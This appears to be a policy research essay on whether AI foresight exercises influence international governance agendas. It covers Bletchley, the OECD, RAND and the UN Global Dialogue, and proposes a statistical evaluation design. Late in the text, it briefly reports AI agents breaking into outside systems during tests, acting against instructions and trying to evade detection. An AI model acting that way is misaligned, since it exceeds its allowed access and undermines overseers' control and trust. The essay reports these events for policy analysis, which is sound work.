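|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris workshop, 2021 | None found | None found | None found | None found |
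| *Intelligence Rising*, 2020–24 | Evaluation announced in 2024 | None found | None found | None found |
| OECD expert survey, 2023 | Members' criticisms | Not done (one round of scoring) | None found | Scenarios from the group's work informed an OECD strategy meeting |
| UK government scenarios, 2023 and 2026 | Public reactions to the 2023 set | None found | None found | Health department adapted the 2026 set |
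| UN expert survey, 2024 | None found | Not done (one survey) | None found | UN advisory body used it in its final report |
| Global AI Dialogues, 2024 | Final survey of policy views | None found | None found | None found |
| Ottawa workshop, 2025 | Comments invited on a draft | None found | None found | None found |
| RAND European exercises, 2026 | None found | None found | None found | None found |
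| Geneva exercise, 2026 | None found | None found | None found | Promised for later meetings |

All three recorded uses took place inside the organisation or government that ran the exercise. Findings may be easiest to use where they were produced. Organisers may also notice only the uses within their own institutions, and a delegation elsewhere may have quoted the Ottawa workshop without telling them.

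A proper measure of learning would be most useful for *Intelligence Rising*, because one of the exercise's two stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Its published lessons come from the facilitators, but in 2024 Gruetzemacher and colleagues said a separate evaluation with the players was forthcoming. They had also noticed that players in later years arrived knowing more about AI risk, and ChatGPT's release may explain much of that change. An organiser who compared players in 2020 with players in 2024 could therefore credit the game with something players had learned from the news.

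### An evaluation that organisers could afford

A better evaluation would measure the same people twice and compare them with similar people who did not take part. It could work like this:

1. Before the exercise, every invitee privately scores the same ten issues from 0 to 10 for how much time a named dialogue should give them, and can add an issue that is missing.
2. The organiser randomly assigns some invitees to the exercise and the rest to an ordinary briefing of the same length on the same subject. People in the briefing group can do the exercise later.
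3. Everyone scores the issues again at the end of the day, and once more three months later.
4. After twelve months, the organiser looks for specific proposals from the exercise in delegations' submissions, chairs' papers and programmes, and asks both groups what they did with the material.

The briefing matters because any day spent thinking about AI might change someone's priorities. If both groups' priorities change equally, organisers could save a good deal of money by sending a briefing instead.

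Before starting, the organiser should name one main outcome, such as the score for the issue the exercise covered. If the exercise had no effect and the tests were independent, testing all ten issues at the usual 5% level would give about a 40% chance of at least one false positive. A higher score would show that the exercise changed people's priorities, but not that it improved them.

Participants can use codes instead of their names, which would respect the Chatham House Rule. Colleagues from the same delegation will talk to each other, so the organiser should assign whole delegations to one group or the other. Scoring ten issues takes a few minutes, so even senior diplomats might agree to do it.

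The number of people is a harder problem. For two equal groups, the usual approximation is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here n is the number of people per group, and d is the difference to be detected, in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference of size d, called power, at 80%. If diplomats' scores for an issue have a standard deviation of 2 points and the organiser wants to detect a difference of 1 point, d is 0.5 and n is about 63. A small correction raises n to 64, or 128 people in all.

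Single sessions often seat 15 to 30 people. With 15 in each group, a difference would have to be just over one standard deviation, or about 2 points on this scale, for the organiser to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A workshop that shifted diplomats' average score by 2 points out of 10 would be remarkable. A smaller, more realistic effect would often go undetected, and somebody might wrongly conclude that the exercise did nothing.

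Organisers could pool several sessions, but people in a session influence one another, so 16 scores from one session contain less information than 16 independent scores. Statisticians allow for this clustering by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people per session and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between sessions. The table assumes that each session has 16 people and that the briefings also take place in groups.

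| ρ | Multiplier | People per group | Sessions per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 64 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 1.75 | 112 | 7 |
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 160 | 10 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 256 | 16 |

These are minimum figures, because estimates from only a few sessions are uncertain. Nobody seems to have published a value of ρ for AI exercises, so the first organisers to pool their data would have to guess it.

Adjusting for participants' scores from before the exercise removes much of the noise, because people who start with a high score for an issue tend to finish with one. If the correlation between earlier and later scores is 0.7, the required number of people falls by about half, since 1 − 0.7² is 0.51. The 112 people per group in the second row would become roughly 57, who would need four sessions. The whole evaluation would then need eight sessions and about 128 people, half of whom would attend only a briefing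 at first.

That is too many for most organisers alone, but four institutions could each run one exercise and one briefing. They would need to use the same questionnaire, and each would have to assign its own invitees at random to one or the other, so that differences between countries are not mistaken for effects of the exercise. Each institution could use its own scenario, but the pooled result would then apply only to exercises of this kind in general. Organisers could not tell from it whether, for example, a scenario about a shipping crisis works better than one about a cyberattack.

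Pooling helps much less with the twelve-month check, because the organisers would be following proposals into only a handful of dialogues, too few for a meaningful average. They should write down the exact proposals and the date before looking for them, so that they can't later count a vague resemblance as a success. Twelve months suits the UN Dialogue, which meets once a year, because it covers one full round of choosing topics.

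## What the documents show about real agendas

An organiser who writes down a workshop's proposals in advance can watch for them in later documents. For dialogues that have already taken place, researchers have to work backwards, usually by process tracing. They put the documents in order of date, look for an issue that appears first in an exercise and later in an agenda, and check whether something else could explain it. For an AI dialogue, the work has four steps:

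1. Collect the dated texts, including drafts, from the exercise to the final agenda.
2. Look for details so specific that the people who wrote the agenda are unlikely to have thought of them independently.
3. Identify a person or document that could have carried each detail from the exercise to the agenda.
4. List the rival explanations and look for the traces that each would have left.

A hypothetical example shows why the details must be specific. Suppose a researcher initially estimates a 10% chance that a workshop influenced an agenda, or odds of 1 to 9. The researcher then multiplies those odds by the probability of the finding if the workshop had influence, divided by its probability if the workshop had none.

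| Finding | Probability with influence | Probability without influence | Revised chance of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both texts mention safe AI | 95% | 90% | 10.5% |
| Both texts share an unusual phrase | 30% | 1% | 77% |
| The unusual phrase is missing from the agenda | 70% | 99% | 7% |

The ratio in the second row is 30, so the odds become 30 to 9. The shared theme in the first row is almost no evidence. The missing phrase is also weak evidence, because even an influential workshop often leaves no recognisable wording behind.

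The third step is occasionally easy. Brookings, for example, states that it distributed its account of the summer's AI summits to participants before a dialogue on 23 July 2026. Participants may not have read it, but most AI exercises don't leave even a record of distribution.

### Bletchley Park, 2023

The Government Office for Science wrote its first AI scenarios to inform the Bletchley summit of November 2023. The scenario report is Annex C to the summit's discussion paper, *Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI*, which the UK government published about a week before the summit. But the annex is dated January 2024, two months after the summit, and the full report appeared only in April 2025. Before the summit, the Office published a companion paper, *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, which draws on the same evidence. It consulted more than 70 experts for the two papers.

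The delegates held their main discussions in roundtables, whose topics the government had announced in mid-October. On 1 November, 28 countries and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration. The table shows which of the scenarios' main issues appear in each text.

| Issue in the scenarios | Discussion paper | Roundtable topics | Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, such as cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
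| Capabilities that are hard to predict | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open release of capable models | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI replacing workers | Yes | No | No |
| Power concentrated in a few companies | Yes | No | No |

The first row is a broad match that proves little, since anyone planning an AI safety summit in 2023 would have included misuse. The second and third rows are more interesting. One roundtable was about "unpredictable advances" in frontier AI, and its description included the implications for open-source development. One of the five scenarios, Unpredictable Advanced AI, is about the release of highly capable but unpredictable open-source models. That combination is fairly specific, but the scenario team and the summit team worked for the same government and could consult the same experts, so either team could have got the idea from the other, or both could have got it from someone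 else.

The jobs row is evidence against the scenarios as a source of the agenda. AI Disrupts the Workforce was one of only five scenarios, and the discussion paper had a section on the labour market. Yet the roundtable descriptions left jobs out, and the declaration mentions employment only as one of many areas where AI is in use. The government's decision in September to concentrate on misuse and loss of control explains the omission better than anything in the scenarios does.

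Public debate about AI is another good explanation for the summit's focus on extreme risks, and the government might have chosen much the same topics without any scenarios. In March 2023 a large group of AI experts and entrepreneurs signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The Government Office for Science itself describes how a heated debate about catastrophic risk then led to calls for governments to treat it as a global priority.

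The link between the scenarios and the summit's background papers is therefore documented, and a link to the roundtable topics is plausible. The declaration, however, can be explained without the scenarios. For instance, the Office listed stronger international collaboration among its low-regret steps, and the declaration calls for international cooperation, but summit declarations usually do.

### From the OECD to RAND

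Governments at Bletchley also agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It became the International AI Safety Report. The OECD writes that *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* contributed "empirical foresight" to the safety assessment in the 2026 edition. RAND Europe and its partners then based their crisis exercises for European officials on that edition.

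| Link | What probably passed along | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OECD trajectories to Safety Report | Estimates of how capable AI might be by 2030 | Documented |
| Safety Report to RAND exercises | Evidence about misuse and open-weight models | Documented |
| OECD trajectories to RAND exercises | General expectations about capability, at most | Plausible |
| RAND exercises to a summit agenda | Nothing so far | Absent |

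The organisations concerned have described the first two links, but the third doesn't follow automatically. The OECD's trajectories describe what AI might be able to do. They don't include a state-backed company, a criminal campaign or a cabinet that has to respond, which are the main elements of RAND's crisis. The issues that RAND reported also don't include anything specific to the OECD's work, such as its variant in which AI's memory remains poor. A long report's evidence about cyberattacks can influence later work even if its section about 2030 does not.

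This chain is unlikely to have shaped the summit in India, because the Safety Report came out in early February 2026, about two weeks before the summit opened, and India had settled on its seven working groups the previous year. One of them was on safe and trusted AI, which is again too broad to trace to anything. Speakers could still have used the report in their sessions. RAND's findings came out in July 2026, after the India summit and after the UN had set its themes, so the first summit agenda they could plausibly affect is the one for 2027.

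The OECD also addressed the UN directly, in a written submission to the Global Dialogue. The OECD (2026) offered its definition of an AI incident, a common framework for reporting incidents, a database of more than 2,200 policy initiatives and its analysis of AI agents. It promised insights on "emerging AI capabilities" but did not mention any scenario work, including the four trajectories it had published earlier that year. When the UN asked whether its themes missed any emerging issues, the OECD replied that the theme on AI's social, economic and other implications would capture most of them.

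This may have been a sensible choice, since answers were limited to 300 words and a definition is easier for a diplomat to use than four scenarios for 2030. But if an organisation doesn't mention its own scenarios when the UN asks for ideas, other people are unlikely to mention them.

### How the UN chose four clusters

The UN Dialogue is the best documented of the three cases. General Assembly resolution 79/325 lists seven areas for discussion in paragraphs 4(a) to 4(g). On 1 April 2026 the co-chairs circulated the United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue*, which grouped the seven areas into four clusters and cited the resolution paragraph behind each one. The final titles are in the United Nations' published answers to common questions.

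| Paragraphs | Draft title | Final title |
|---|---|---|
| 4(c) | AI opportunities and implications: societal, cultural and economic dimensions | AI opportunities and implications: social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical dimensions |
| 4(b), 4(g) | Bridging AI divides: capacity-building, access and digital foundations | Unchanged |
| 4(a), 4(d) | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI: responsible and interoperable approaches | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI: interoperability and compatibility of approaches |
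| 4(e), 4(f) | Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights: transparency, accountability and human oversight | Unchanged |

Only two titles changed, and both moved closer to the resolution. One now repeats, in the same order, the six adjectives in paragraph 4(c)'s "social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications". The other replaces the co-chairs' looser wording with "interoperability and compatibility", from paragraph 4(d). This shared wording is a documented link between the resolution and the agenda. The United Nations also explains that the clusters "do not reopen or renegotiate" the seven areas and that the co-chairs grouped the areas in response to feedback from member states.

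The consultation gave outsiders little room to change this. The UN received 1,532 written submissions, but the deadline was 30 April, four weeks after the draft came out. The OECD, for example, wrote its answers to fit the co-chairs' proposed clusters. The form asked respondents to choose up to four of the resolution's seven areas, as the submission from CCG, an Indian research centre, and GNI, a digital rights coalition, shows (CCG and GNI, 2026). Anyone with a different issue had to raise it under the question about emerging topics.

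Among respondents, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to IT-Online. A ranking can determine what a meeting discusses only if the organisers are willing to leave something out. The co-chairs kept all seven areas, so the different priorities had no visible effect on the choice of themes.

Some diplomats and experts had wanted a narrower agenda. The UN Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) describes a meeting on 5 February at which ambassadors, UN officials, companies and civil society favoured a selective agenda that would take up issues in phases. In April, Global Partners Digital (2026) and five other civil society groups asked for a tightly defined agenda, with "red lines" for unacceptable uses of AI among its three priorities. The European Union's priorities were closer to the result. Digital Watch's *AI governance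 priorities outlined by EU at UN dialogue* reports that the EU called for a focus on responsible innovation, human rights, capacity-building and interoperability. But the EU spoke in May, after the draft had come out, so the resemblance doesn't show that it shaped the clusters.

Neither the draft note nor the UN's published answers mention a scenario, a foresight exercise or a crisis simulation. The co-chairs wrote that consultations, bilateral discussions and side events had informed their proposal, but they didn't name any, so a scenario workshop could have been among them. Researchers could also check the automatic transcripts that the UN has published, such as the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, which covers almost three hours on safety. If a delegate quoted a scenario during the discussion, the transcript should include it. That would be evidence that the scenario was used,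 but not that it influenced the choice of themes.

One of the co-chairs' decisions does suggest that crisis exercises had little influence. They put open-source software and open AI models in the cluster on bridging divides, next to capacity-building. In RAND's exercises, the ministers lost their leverage because of an open-weight model. Someone who worked on the draft after an exercise like that would have been more likely to put open models in the safety cluster. The co-chairs treated them mainly as a way for poorer countries to get access to AI, which is also the most natural reading of paragraph 4(g), on *developing* such models.

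### What got into the co-chairs' summary

In their 18-page summary, released on 8 September 2026, the co-chairs identified four areas of emerging convergence, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. First, AI has great promise if governments weigh opportunities against risks and build capacity as well as access. Second, divides in computing power, data and skills persist. Third, governments must consider human rights, particularly the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life. Fourth, no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

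Most of this repeats the resolution. The exception is children, whom none of the seven areas or four cluster titles mentions. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that child protection stood out among the recurring themes. So a specific issue could reach the summary without being on the list of themes.

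The UN's own leaders are the most obvious source of the one clear addition to the list, child protection. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that, at the opening ceremony, Secretary-General António Guterres said any future agreement must prioritise the safety of children, and the President of the General Assembly spoke about sexual deepfakes. Guterres also announced an AI Child Safety Pledge. Others probably raised the subject earlier in the consultations, and it came up throughout the side events. The addition is better explained by senior people repeating a concern that few governments would publicly oppose than by foresight, because child protection was not a leading finding of any of the main AI scenario sets or exercises.

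New York University's centre provides a useful comparison, because it had proposed an agenda of its own six months before the Dialogue. In January, Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, suggested a roadmap with three pillars: managing AI's risks, distributing its rewards and aligning its rules. Each pillar had two outcomes, which the authors based on gaps that member states had identified:

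- a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models
- a declaration on AI and information integrity
- a framework for access to computing power, data and skills
- guidelines for using AI in public administration
- a mechanism to make different countries' rules compatible
- a paper on options for coordinating international institutions

Access and compatible rules appear in the four clusters, but both were already in the resolution. The more distinctive ideas, such as the evaluation framework and the declaration, are missing from the cluster titles and the four convergences. The roadmap also required governments to negotiate annexes, but the Dialogue is not a negotiating forum.

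A detailed conventional proposal, written for this meeting and published before the draft note, therefore had no clearer effect than the scenario work did. This makes it harder to attribute the absence of scenarios to the method. The resolution fixed the themes in August 2025, so anyone who wanted to change them, with or without scenarios, had to persuade the governments negotiating it.

Claims that a meeting built on earlier work need the same check of dates. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Governance for Humanity Lab for shared incident reporting and crisis protocols. It then says the Geneva meeting "built on this work" by proposing a "Dialogue of Dialogues" to connect existing initiatives. But the co-chairs had already put a session with that name in their April draft. The Lab's work could have influenced the name only if the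 co-chairs knew of it before then, and connecting existing initiatives is such a common idea at the UN that they could easily have thought of it without the Lab.

### Do crises set agendas instead?

Chatham House offered a rival explanation of how AI governance changes in its March 2026 paper, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, arguing that durable international rules "rarely emerge through foresight alone" and more often follow a disaster. The 1986 Chernobyl accident led to conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked. After the 2007–08 financial crisis, governments set up the Financial Stability Board and agreed stricter rules for banks. The WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 led countries to strengthen their national cyber authorities.

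The paper uses the idea of a focusing event, a rare and highly visible shock that concentrates harm and attracts sustained attention. It changes how political leaders see the risks of doing nothing, and can temporarily weaken those who would normally block action. The opportunity to act then ends as attention moves elsewhere.

These cases are a biased sample. All of them begin with a crisis, so they cannot show how often governments agree on rules without one. Governments did meet at Bletchley and create the UN Dialogue without any AI disaster. The financial and cyber crises were also both followed by some action, though Chatham House partly offsets this bias by including COVID-19 as a cautionary tale of a disjointed response.

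Crisis and foresight can work together. Chatham House itself says that responses work best when institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist. On this view, a crisis determines when governments act, but they choose from options shaped by earlier preparation. If the strong version of the crisis account is right, new issues should appear after a shock, whereas if the milder version is right, old proposals should gain more powerful supporters.

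In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, and METR published an investigation in August. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had entered real outside systems during tests. It later assessed these incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

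On 23 September the UN Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI and international security. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio warned that some companies' AI agents had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, also spoke.

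On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). On 23 November, Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

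The table sets these proposals beside earlier ones.

| Proposal | Before the disclosures | After the disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Common definition and reporting of incidents | OECD submission to the UN | Bengio and Altman at the Security Council; alerts in the Paris Call |
| Outside evaluation of advanced models | Camelli and de Mooij, January | Amodei at the Security Council; testing in the Paris Call |
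| Trusted channels for sharing threats | Chatham House, March | Altman at the Security Council |
| Agreed prohibitions | Global Partners Digital, April | Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons |
| A global governance mechanism | Guterres, 6 July | Guterres, 23 November, with a one-year target |

Every proposal on the right has a predecessor on the left, which fits the milder version of the crisis account. The clearest change is in who was making the proposals. Before July, incident reporting was mainly a specialist subject. By September, the head of a company whose agents had broken into another firm was recommending it to the Security Council. Guterres's appeal also became more urgent. At the July opening, he had named four priorities: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).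 His November appeal concentrated on risk and had a target date.

Rebecca Finlay, who co-led the Dialogue's discussion of safety, published a similar view in September. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) writes that the risks are now "at our front door" but that the roadmap for dealing with them is already available.

There are reasons not to make too much of the table. So many people had published proposals by July 2026 that a determined reader could find a predecessor for almost anything. Warnings about increasingly capable AI systems could also have affected the Security Council and Paris, even without the break-ins. The same centre at New York University reported in September that the debate over AI had "intensified sharply in recent weeks", with researchers and executives giving such warnings and disagreeing over whether to slow development. The Council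 had also held a high-level debate on AI in September 2025, so its meeting in 2026 was not necessarily a response to that summer's events.

The experts and company heads quoted at the Security Council cannot put an item on a UN programme, so their recommendations are not yet an agenda, either. The Paris Call is better evidence that governments took up incident alerts after the break-ins, but only six did. Its timing makes it plausible that the break-ins influenced it, but documenting that link would require a statement from the organisers or an earlier draft without the alerts.

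The co-chairs' summary can't settle the matter. None of its four convergences is about incidents or loss of control, but although it came out after the first disclosures, it covers a meeting that had ended on 7 July. The break-ins also weren't obviously a focusing event in Chatham House's sense, since they did little harm compared with Chernobyl, so a weak response to them wouldn't show that governments would respond weakly to something worse.

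Foresight may have played a role in the left-hand column. In 2025, The Future Society brought experts together in Athens to discuss serious AI incidents. They connected incident monitoring with red lines, arguing that records of real incidents could provide the evidence for setting and enforcing those lines. The organisers transcribed the closed discussion and removed the names, so there is a dated record of the ideas but not of who proposed them. The meeting may have helped to prepare the later proposals, but it is one of several possible sources, since the OECD had already published its definition of an AI incident in May 2024.

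### The 2027 meetings

The second UN Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, back-to-back with a UN forum on science and technology for development. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

Unlike the first co-chairs, who could keep every theme, the co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue on AI also have to seek agreement among governments on priority areas. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the resulting "common understandings" will feed into a high-level review, in September 2027, of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. A priority list that included every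 theme would be of little use to the review, so rankings and scenarios have a better chance of affecting the result this time.

The most promising route for scenario work may be the UN's scientific panel on AI, which has to present its findings at every Dialogue. Its preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, too late to influence the choice of themes for Geneva, but its next annual report will inform the New York meeting. Bengio co-chairs the panel and chairs the International AI Safety Report, which has already used the OECD's trajectories, so the trajectories could plausibly reach the Dialogue through the panel.

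The UN also opens a portal for written submissions before each Dialogue, and develops the subtopics and guiding questions through consultations. An organiser could use the portal to submit a finding from a crisis exercise in a few distinctive sentences, ideally before the co-chairs write their draft. Chatham House and AI Safety Asia promised to take the results of their Geneva exercise to the second Dialogue. Their influence would be much easier to trace if they published those results with a date.

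Geneva is due to host again in 2027, when Switzerland holds the next AI summit. Organisers of foresight exercises would need to persuade Swiss officials but would not be confined to the seven areas of a UN resolution. Guterres's target date for a global framework is November 2027, after the New York meeting and the review of the Compact. His term ends in December 2026, so the next Secretary-General will decide whether to keep the target.
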